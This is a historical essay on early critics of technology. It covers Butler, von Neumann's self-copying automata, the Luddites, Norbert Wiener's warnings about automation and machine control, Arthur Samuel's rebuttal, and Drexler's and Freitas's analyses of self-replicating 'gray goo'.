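# Early calls for restraint on technology: self-replicating machines, automation and the digital economy

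## What the critics feared and what they asked for

Since the 1940s, several people who built computers or worked close to those who did have argued that society should slow, redesign or give up some technologies. Some feared machines and organisms that copy themselves, and others feared that computers would take away ordinary people's work and income. Many of their predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

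Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he refused to help with missile research, and he later warned that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Eric Drexler (born 1955), an American engineer, popularized nanotechnology in 1986 with a book that also described "gray goo", a scenario in which tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves. Bill Joy (born 1954), cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, proposed in 2000 that scientists stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, a policy he called relinquishment. Jaron Lanier (born 1960), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief that computers will surpass people the same year. In 2013 he criticized "siren servers",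 his name for powerful networks that profit from data people provide without pay. A looser group forecast job loss. A committee wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1964, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford wrote about it in 2009, and the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson (born 1962) and Andrew McAfee (born 1967) did so in 2011.

### Why copying differs from ordinary production

A self-replicating technology is a machine, organism or program that makes working copies of itself, so its numbers can grow exponentially. Bacteria and computer worms both do this. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin (2020) add that a self-replicating machine must gather and process its own raw materials, and that it can do so only in a certain range of environments. They write that, strictly speaking, nothing reproduces by itself, because copying always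 requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. A virus, for example, can copy itself only inside a cell.

A factory that makes one car an hour will keep making one car an hour until somebody builds a second factory. With a replicator, every product is also a new factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), reprints an example that Drexler gave in 1986. He supposed a machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, and so needs 1,000 seconds to build one copy. If only the original machine builds, the total rises by one every 1,000 seconds, but if the copies build too, the total doubles in that time, giving 2ⁿ machines after *n* rounds.

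| Time | Rounds | Machines if only the original builds | Machines if the copies build too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 h 47 min | 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 5 h | 18 | 19 | 262,144 |
| 10 h | 36 | 37 | 68,719,476,736 |

After ten hours, the 68 billion machines would together weigh only about a milligram if they were made of carbon. Drexler estimated that they would weigh a ton within a day. Anyone watching for trouble would see almost nothing for most of that time and then have a few hours to act. The arithmetic holds only while materials, energy and room last, and real bacteria run out of all three long before they weigh a ton. How far an artificial replicator could get before reaching such limits depends on chemistry and engineering.

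Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that self-replication set newer technologies apart from older weapons. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network, and he was far more worried about copying in the physical world.

### Butler's letter and von Neumann's automata

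The idea of machines that make machines first attracted an optimist, the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes the plan he published in 1833 for machines that would cast their own parts from moulds. Etzler assumed that their number would grow tenfold each year and that nobody would need to work.

Thirty years later, Samuel Butler (1835–1902) presented the same prospect as a threat. Butler was an Englishman who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep and, as Taylor and Dorin recount, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863, he applied evolution to machinery. He wrote that all machines descend from the lever, and that usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for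 animals. Machines were improving much faster than animals and gaining the power to regulate themselves, so people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines still had no reproductive organs and depended on people to make their successors, but machinery already helped to make machinery, and people had every reason to want more of that. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone thought this impossible, that proved people's servitude to machines had already begun.

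It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the letter. Commentators still disagree over whether it supports Darwin's theory or mocks it, and in 1865 Butler described machines much more warmly, as extra limbs of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), they were a danger again, as parasites. The novel also points out that no machine has to copy itself by itself, because a group of different machines can build one another, much as a society reproduces itself.

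People could only speculate about whether a machine could copy itself until the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) worked out a design. In lectures in Illinois in December 1949, later published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he began with a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since it has to hold a full description of the product and the rules for making it. On that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated descendants.

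He imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and contracting "muscles". It has three components:

- A is a builder. Given a tape that describes any machine, it builds that machine and uses up the tape.
- B is a copier. Given any tape, it produces two.
- C is a controller. It runs B, then A, then ties the new machine to the leftover tape and cuts the pair loose.

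None of the three can reproduce alone, but the combination can if it is given a tape that describes A + B + C. B turns the one tape into two, A uses one to build a new A + B + C, and C attaches the other to the new machine, which can then do the same. If B makes three tapes instead of two, the original machine keeps one and can start again.

The tape in von Neumann's design describes only the machinery. This avoids an infinite regress, because a machine that contained a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on. As Taylor and Dorin explain, the builder reads the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

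Von Neumann then added a fourth device, D, to the description. The machine now makes a D with every copy of itself, so it is a factory as well as a replicator. A random change in the part of the tape that describes D is a mutation in the biological sense, because all later generations inherit it. A change in the part that describes A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile. He concluded that machines below a critical size, which he guessed was millions of parts, can make only simpler machines. Above that size the process can become "explosive", by which he meant that machines could produce ever more capable successors.

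Von Neumann was not a critic of technology. He wanted complex automata that could solve hard scientific problems. His design left out fuel, energy and repair. A later version, on a grid of squares, needed about 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape, and nobody ran even a simplified form on a computer until 1995. But he had shown that self-copying requires nothing unique to living things, and later objections to self-copying machines have concerned engineering and cost.

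### Harm from copies and harm to livelihoods

A self-replicating machine does physical harm by multiplying. One release, accidental or deliberate, is enough, and there may be no way to recall the copies. Economic harm occurs when machines work exactly as their owners intended and the workers they replace lose their wages, or when a company earns money from something that people supply for nothing. This harm doesn't depend on machines copying themselves. It spreads as fast as firms buy and install equipment, and governments can step in along the way with taxes, wage laws and benefits.

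The novelist George Eliot combined fears of self-replication and job loss in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work, then the most skilled, and eventually humans die out. Later critics mostly concentrated on one of these fears. Drexler and Joy wrote chiefly about self-replication, while Wiener, Lanier and the forecasters of job loss wrote more about work and pay.

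### The Luddites

People who complain about machines are often called "Luddites", a word now commonly used for someone who hates technology. The original Luddites were skilled textile workers, mainly in the English Midlands and North, who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, denies that they opposed machinery in general. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, stocking knitters objected to wide frames that produced shoddy material, and to employers who hired workers without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. War had closed export markets, and food was expensive. The movement faded after the government lifted its trade restrictions and sent in spies and soldiers, food prices fell, and some employers made concessions on wages and machines.

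The documents in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* mostly support Binfield. A Nottingham magistrate wrote in February 1812 that the leading motive was resentment of the hosiers, or stocking dealers, who paid less than the going price. He added that cloth taken by one frame-breaker was returned the next day. But a reward poster from January 1812 describes an attack on five frames at Lenton whose operators certified that they were earning the full price and had no complaint. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand with heavy shears, objected to the machine itself. The shearing frame required far less skill to do the same job.

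The standard reply to the Luddites dates from their own time. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" argued that machinery makes goods cheaper, cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, and larger sales create more work. The writer claimed that four times as many spinners and weavers had jobs as before the machines came, partly because small children could now earn their own living. With that explanation the writer came close to conceding the Luddites' complaint, since a child's wage in a mill did not help a craftsman who had lost his trade.

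Joy wrote "I am not a Luddite" after several paragraphs about his career in software and microprocessors. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who published a reply to his essay, agreed that he was not. The denial protected his standing as a builder of technology, whose warning is hard to dismiss as ignorance. It also separated him from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy's essay quotes Kaczynski at length and calls him "clearly a Luddite". Joy took one passage of Kaczynski's reasoning seriously but rejected the rest.

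### The kinds of restraint

The critics asked for quite different things, and the requests differ most in how many people have to agree.

Refusing to take part needs one person's decision, as with Wiener and missiles. It slows a project only if the refuser's skills are scarce.

Redesign keeps the technology but removes the dangerous capability, so designers must agree to it. Freitas and Merkle list several methods for replicators: an expiry date, a counter that cuts the power after a set number of copies, or the omission of a vital function so that the machine cannot copy itself without outside help. They note that limiting only the number of generations or only the number of copies per machine is not enough, because a machine could make any number of sterile offspring, and a line of machines limited to two offspring each could continue forever. If each machine can make five copies and copying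 stops after three generations, the total can never exceed 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156.

Regulation binds everyone within a country as long as the state enforces it and does not repeal it. The croppers once had the support of a sixteenth-century law that banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of cloth before shearing. Parliament repealed the law in 1809, two years before the Luddite attacks began.

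Some critics wanted to keep the machines running and share the gains by paying the people who lost out. English weavers sought a legal minimum wage, but Parliament rejected the bill in 1808. Lanier similarly proposed that companies pay people for their data. Such payments can address economic harm, but they can't stop a self-replicating machine that has escaped.

Giving up the technology is the most demanding form of restraint. Nearly everyone able to build it has to agree, the agreement has to last, and the technology's benefits are lost. If the technology can replicate itself, a single defector might be enough to undo the agreement. Butler demanded in his letter that people give up all machinery, and Joy demanded that they give up certain lines of research.

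### Technological determinism

Every one of these requests assumes that people have a choice. Technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and determines what happens to society, denies this. The Middlebury College reference entry *Technological Determinism* divides the belief into two claims: that technical development follows a path beyond the reach of culture or politics, and that technology then organises society in ways that further its own development. A person can hold either claim alone. Anyone who asks for restraint has to reject the first, because restraint is only possible if people can change the path. They usually accept much of the second, because a technology that changed little would need no restraint. Butler takes a fully determinist position in his last lines, where he treats the impossibility of destroying the machines as proof of their mastery.

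The usual objection to technological determinism is that demand comes first. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of companies developing new drugs because people want treatments. Determinism based on competition is harder to answer. Even if nobody wants a weapon or a labour-saving machine for its own sake, states and firms will adopt it if they would otherwise lose to rivals that have it. Restraint is then possible, but it means giving up an advantage, and it lasts only while rivals hold back as well.

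In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, the historian G. Pascal Zachary (2026) complains that determinism still dominates public debate long after most scholars of technology abandoned it. His main example is the US senator Bernie Sanders, who in an October 2025 video spoke of AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Sanders went on to propose a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, so he plainly thought politics could change the outcome.

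Zachary's other example is a warning that hastened the development it warned about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. The letter set off the discussions in Washington that led to the Manhattan Project. Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb. After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, Einstein deeply regretted signing the letter.

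## Norbert Wiener and the factory without workers, 1947 to 1960

During the Second World War, Wiener wrote a technical paper for the US National Defense Research Committee. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947. Over the next thirteen years, he extended his worry about weapons to factories, and then to any machine that acts faster than people can follow.

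### The refusal of 1947

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) admitted that he was breaking the scholarly custom of sharing information with anyone who seriously wants it. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that giving out information was not always innocent. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He thought that publishing information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. The last claim was too sweeping, since within a decade the US Army was installing guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers.

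Wiener also disliked military secrecy. Wartime rules had stopped scientists on the same project from talking to one another. He expected that if such rules lasted into peacetime, they would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He conceded that he was now censoring himself, but he considered this different because he had a say in it.

He also conceded that his refusal would not keep the paper from the company, because the government owned it and could supply it. He could "only protest *pro forma*". But he could withhold future work that "irresponsible militarists" might misuse, and he could publish his letter so that other scientists would think about the question before somebody put it to them.

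### The letter to Walter Reuther

In the same year Wiener was writing *Cybernetics*, the book that named his field. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained that a fast computer could serve as the nervous system of a factory. It would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, control motors, and use gauges on the motors to check what they had actually done. He thought an assembly line without workers needed only the kind of engineering effort that had gone into radar during the war.

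Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. A labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but once the change was complete, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener compared the machines to slaves. Although they do not suffer, anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's terms. He did not know whether losing menial work would be good for humanity, but he was sure that the decision should not be judged by the money saved.

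Two years later a leading industrial corporation, which Wiener did not name, asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He turned it down and wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). His letter of 13 August 1949, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, sets out the advice he could have given. The company would build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments and moving shafts, with sensors to check the shafts' positions. Engineers would adapt the computer to each industry by "taping", or programming, it. Because one design could serve many industries, manufacturers could mass-produce it, and the result would be "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line.

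He wrote that under the existing industrial system, the unemployment from such plants could "only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry had to replace them at once, large-scale unemployment might follow within two years.

Wiener told Reuther that the union could either get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that worked for labour's benefit, or decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. He promised to support either course and asked for no payment. If the union did neither, he would have to look for an industrial firm with an honest labour policy, and he knew of none that was honest and strong enough to keep control of the results.

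Ownership only requires the union to act early, although workers outside it would gain nothing and the profits would last only as long as its lead. Suppression requires every rival to hold back too. Wiener had already written in *Cybernetics* that he and his colleagues "do not even have the choice of suppressing" the new techniques. Perhaps he thought a union could do what scientists could not. A strong union can keep a machine out of the plants where its members work, but it has no control over laboratories or over plants it has not organised.

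### Why refusing alone does not stop others

Wiener told Reuther that the ideas behind the automatic factory were "very much in the air" and that other people would soon be urging them on industry. One person's refusal would therefore probably not stop the work. If twenty engineers could design the system and each had a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty would refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The project would probably go ahead even though almost everyone who could build it was against it.

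Refusal also affects who does the work. Wiener expected that if people with his scruples withdrew, the field would be left to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". If he was right, a scrupulous engineer who leaves may make the outcome worse. But anybody can use this argument to justify staying in any project, since they can nearly always imagine a worse replacement. Wiener did not use it to justify staying. He told Reuther that he did not want to be personally responsible for mass unemployment, which is a reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing. Researchers who have recently resigned from AI companies have faced the same choice.

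A refusal can still have an effect in at least two ways. If it is public, it can persuade others, so that the twenty engineers no longer decide independently. Wiener plainly hoped for this when he published the 1947 letter. A refusal can also delay the first working example. Greg Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes a remark Wiener made in 1954, that a country which arms itself sooner or later arms its enemies as well. Adamson explains that much of the cost of a new weapon goes on finding out whether it can work, and the first country to build one shows everyone else that it can. Whoever declines to go first therefore withholds that knowledge. This matters less when everyone already believes the thing is possible, and by Wiener's own account the automatic factory had reached that stage by 1949.

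In *Cybernetics*, Wiener settled on a compromise for his own work. He would explain the new techniques to the public and keep to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some people hoped that a better understanding of human beings and society would outweigh the power that cybernetics gave to the unscrupulous, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

### What came of the warnings

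Wiener had approached other union leaders before Reuther. Before finishing *Cybernetics*, he spoke to one or two senior officials of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation to which the UAW belonged. They were sympathetic, but neither he nor they could interest anyone else. Wiener blamed the way unions chose their leaders, who in his view went from the workshop straight into disputes over wages and conditions and never had time to study larger questions. Adamson recounts that Wiener also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. The leader mostly ignored him, but Adamson notes that the prediction came true.

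Reuther answered within four days. In his telegram, which Noble (1995) prints in *Progress without People*, he said he was "deeply interested" and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit after the union finished its negotiations with Ford. But the contact did not lead to the joint planning Wiener wanted, according to a paper quoted in Jonah Sinick's LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. In a speech some years later, Reuther was still hoping for "some formal mechanism" to bring labour and science closer together.

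Reuther pursued neither of Wiener's options, which were for the union to help make the new machines itself or to suppress the ideas behind them. In 1950 the UAW signed a five-year contract with General Motors, giving up the right to bargain over some issues in exchange for pensions, health benefits and wages that rose with prices. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) adds that Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage. An employer who has to pay workers all year saves less by replacing them with machines. As factory jobs continued to disappear, he turned to federal job training and aid for distressed towns. He was unenthusiastic about a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay because he doubted that Americans would use the free time "intelligently". These measures aimed to soften the effects of automation and share its gains, which a union could do through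 ordinary bargaining and lobbying.

Managers and newspapers gave Wiener more attention. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the New York Times asked him for an essay on the machine age in 1949 but rejected two drafts and never printed one. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a dinner for managers in New York, around 1950, where he said war was the greatest danger because the armed forces would take millions of men, industry would replace them with machines, and the machines, being cheaper, would keep the jobs after the war. An executive of the computer maker Remington Rand replied that people accept new tools gradually and that no tool had ever brought a sudden change. But Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees,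 and that they would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years.

Wiener's language grew stronger in 1950. In August he told the Brooklyn Daily Eagle that the country might face a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (story reprinted by the website Afflictor). In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published that year, he wrote that the coming unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted by Paul Mattick, 1962).

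### The 1960 paper on machines that learn

Through most of the 1950s Wiener said the danger came from the people who used the machines. Adamson quotes the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in which Wiener called automatic machinery far too crude to take control of humanity, but warned that some people might use it to control the rest. By the end of 1959 he had become less sure that the machines themselves were harmless. He lectured that December to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal *Science* published a version in May 1960.

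Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by completely rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer.

The simplest kind of game-playing program gives every possible move a score. It measures features of the resulting position, such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and multiplies each by a weight, so that in the simplest case

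score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where the *f*s are the features and the *w*s are the weights. It then plays the move with the highest score. With fixed weights it plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again. A learning program stops from time to time to go over the games already played. It works out which weights would have fitted the won games best and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the program played markedly better than the man who had written it. It was still clumsy in the endgame, because it used the same policy from the first move to the last.

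He drew three conclusions about control. They are separate, and a machine could raise one of the problems without the others.

The first was that the programmer, who chose the list of features but not the final weights, might not be able to say why the program preferred one move to another. Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually. But they might need longer than the machine took to do its work, and then their criticism would come too late.

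Speed was a separate problem, Wiener argued, because people steer by feedback, acting and then correcting themselves when they see what happens. He compared an operator who cannot keep up with a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A switch that stops the machine is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The sorcerer comes home just in time, but Wiener wrote that the boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right spell.

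The third was about purpose. A factory programmed for maximum output of bottles will go on making bottles that nobody wants, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A machine's makers would have to train it on war games instead of real nuclear wars, and if the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might score well and destroy the country. People who cannot interrupt a machine in time had therefore "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes this passage to introduce what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people actually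 want.

The bottle factory is the weakest of these examples. The disaster would happen only if the owner didn't check his warehouse for half a year, and ordinary bookkeeping would prevent it. The war machine is a much stronger example, because a nuclear exchange could be over before anyone had reviewed the first decision.

Wiener again compared the machines with slaves, this time to make a point about obedience. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also submissive, and Wiener argued that nobody can fully have both. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master, and machines that worked at higher and higher levels would bring Samuel Butler's prediction of machine rule closer to coming true.

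In 1960 Wiener asked that people's understanding of their machines develop as fast as the machines' performance, and that scientists try to imagine where new powers might lead. These requests were milder than the one in his letter to Reuther, and did not involve suppressing anything. But if understanding lags behind performance, as he argued, the first request amounts to asking for slower progress, at least in machines that people cannot stop in time. He came close to saying so when he rejected the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead faster is always better.

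### Arthur Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in Science on 16 September 1960 under Wiener's own title, with "A Refutation" added. In a passage preserved in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, Samuel wrote, must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

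Samuel was right that nothing new comes out, in the sense that everything his program did followed from his instructions and the games it had played. But he had given it only a method for finding weights, and the program found the weights itself. If he had been able to foresee its moves, it could hardly have beaten him. In Good (1962), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, called the same claim a cliché that had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems. Creative Computing (1977), an anthology from a computer magazine, explains that a programmer can write general rules for learning without being able to grasp their remote consequences after millions of operations.

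Samuel's point about will does not apply to the bottle factory or the war machine, because both do damage by following instructions exactly, which requires no will. His "subsidiary intentions" allow for this, since a goal derived by rule from the programmer's goal may be one the programmer never thought of and would have rejected.

Samuel had the better argument about Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. A Greek slave manipulated his master because he had interests of his own, such as comfort or freedom, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire interests by becoming more capable. Wiener also claimed that a program that beats its programmer has escaped "the completely effective control" of its maker, but this confuses prediction with control. Losing to his checkers program showed that Samuel could not predict it, but he could still switch it off or rewrite it.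 To show a loss of control, Wiener needed his further argument about speed, which does not apply to checkers because the game is slow enough for a person to switch off the machine.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's calmer papers, from 1952, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener had died in 1964. In a late interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he too had put much of the blame on people. He still thought that machines might get the upper hand, but he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines could do and what people should leave to them.

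### The unemployment forecast and the record

Wiener's forecast of ten to twenty years covered 1959 to 1969. His two-year forecast never had a proper test, because the Korean War, which began in 1950, required far fewer men than the Second World War. Wiener believed that events had proved him right on the main point. In the preface to his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. Official US unemployment was about 5 percent that year and 3.5 percent by 1969.

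Later employment figures also do not support the forecast. Ronald Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, points out that the number of Americans in work rose from 59 million in 1950 to 146 million in 2007. The population only doubled, so a larger share of Americans had jobs in 2007. Noble, who sympathised with Wiener, relied on Canadian unemployment figures, which averaged 4.2 percent in the 1950s and rose each decade to about 11 percent in the early 1990s. He attributed the rise to information technology, but Canadian unemployment fell over the next twenty years while computers spread much further.

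Automation removed a great deal of work in the industry that Wiener had singled out. Harrington (1965) reported in *Statues of Daedalus* that ten men in 1964 could make as many engine blocks as 400 had ten years before. According to the paper that Sinick quotes, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Elsewhere the change was much smaller. A 1960s essay in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries, which had almost half of all civilian jobs. Computers seemed likely to control production in at most 14 of them, and eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, already used little labour.

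In 1981 Samuel attributed the slow arrival of the automatic factory to the difficulty of connecting a computer to the physical world, which Wiener and most other people had underestimated in the early 1950s. Even the most menial factory job depends on eyesight, and engineers in 1981 were only beginning to reproduce it. Computers had done far better at processing information, which Wiener had expected in 1952 to remain largely beyond them. Samuel thought they would have displaced more office workers than factory workers if economic growth had not kept increasing the demand for data processing.

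Sinick criticises Wiener's method as well as his result, arguing that Wiener relied on a single argument that seemed strong, namely that employers will dismiss workers because machines will do the work. In Sinick's view, Wiener gave too little weight to the history of earlier inventions and to the standard economic view that workers replaced by machines move into other jobs. Sinick concludes that the predictions look naive, at least in hindsight.

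Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought that male labour-force participation, which had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent, was a better measure than unemployment. Sinick replied that men now lived longer and studied longer, and that many more women had jobs. Another commenter argued that Wiener's prediction had not failed, because its condition had not yet been met. Wiener had written about machines that devalue the human brain, and so far machines had mostly devalued human limbs. The commenter said that if a machine could do any job a person of average intelligence can do, for less than a living wage, large-scale unemployment would follow and the usual economic adjustments would not prevent it. Sinick answered that machines had already taken over some mental work, such as finding a route or adding up a supermarket bill, and that there were still plenty of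 jobs.

The commenters' defence holds for *Cybernetics*, where Wiener describes what would happen once the second revolution was "accomplished" and gives no date, but not for his letter to Reuther. One commenter had found no place where Wiener gave a time scale, but the letter gives one for factories that Wiener believed engineers could start building at once. That forecast was wrong, mainly because he misjudged how soon a machine could see and handle things as well as a person on an assembly line.

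## Eric Drexler and machines that copy themselves, 1986 to 2004

Von Neumann imagined a self-copying machine floating among ready-made parts such as girders and switches. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described a machine that could make its own parts out of molecules, so it would need only ordinary chemicals. He promoted the technology but warned that it could destroy life on Earth. Over the next eighteen years, engineers estimated how fast such a disaster could spread, and a Nobel laureate argued that the machines were impossible. Drexler came to see the disaster as a distraction from more serious dangers.

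### What an assembler was meant to do

Drexler proposed a molecular machine, called an assembler, that would build objects, including copies of itself, by placing molecules one at a time. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he pictured a box smaller than a living cell, with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and sends mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and for building material. The arm moves each piece of material into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the unfinished object.

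Drexler thought a million placements per second was a modest speed for such an arm. Some enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can also move back and forth about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements per second for the small arm would be like roughly one per minute for a human arm.

Even so, a single assembler could not make anything large enough to see. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build it. The 68 billion copies that Drexler expected after ten hours of doubling could build it in about nine days. Assemblers would be useful only in enormous numbers, and the easiest way to get that many was to let them copy themselves.

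According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler expected molecular assemblers to bring perfectly precise products made without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system. But his chapter "Engines of Destruction" described the gray goo scenario, in which such machines copy themselves outdoors. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days".

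Drexler described the promise and dangers of assemblers together because he believed somebody would develop them whatever anyone else decided. Because of this determinist view, he asked society to prepare for the machines rather than give them up. In Drexler (2004), *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he recalled fearing that readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers.

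One precaution in *Engines of Creation* was the "limited assembler", which could make approved products but not copy itself. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes this scheme. Drexler had cofounded the institute in California to prepare society for advanced technologies. He later told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015) that the book had used a less conservative standard of proof than his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

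### Freitas's calculation

For fourteen years, nobody systematically worked out how fast gray goo could spread. In April 2000, Joy used it as one of his main examples of a technology too dangerous to develop. Within weeks, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to work out its speed. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) called the scenario "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's ecosystems.

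He began by ignoring every obstacle. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and about 23 percent of that is carbon. Replicators made of diamond-like carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The smallest replicator he thought plausible had two arms and a simple computer. It would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and it could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

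If each new part goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total mass *M* grows from its starting value *M*₀ as

*M* = *M*₀ e^(*t*/τ)

where *t* is the time elapsed and τ is the time constant, here 100 seconds. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = τ ln(*M*/*M*₀) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 100 × 76 = 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. The mass doubles every 69 seconds, so half of the conversion takes place in the last 69 seconds. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, and the number of machines doubles every 100 seconds, the same growth takes about three hours. Freitas also tried a time constant of one second, which gives 76 seconds for the whole biosphere, but he thought that speed was probably unachievable.

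He then considered obstacles to the replicators' spread. Replicators with little ability to fly would travel at about the speed of the wind, roughly 10 metres a second, and would take nearly a month to reach the far side of the Earth from a single starting point. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to about six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Travel time would therefore slow the spread from a laboratory accident far more than the spread from a well-organised attack.

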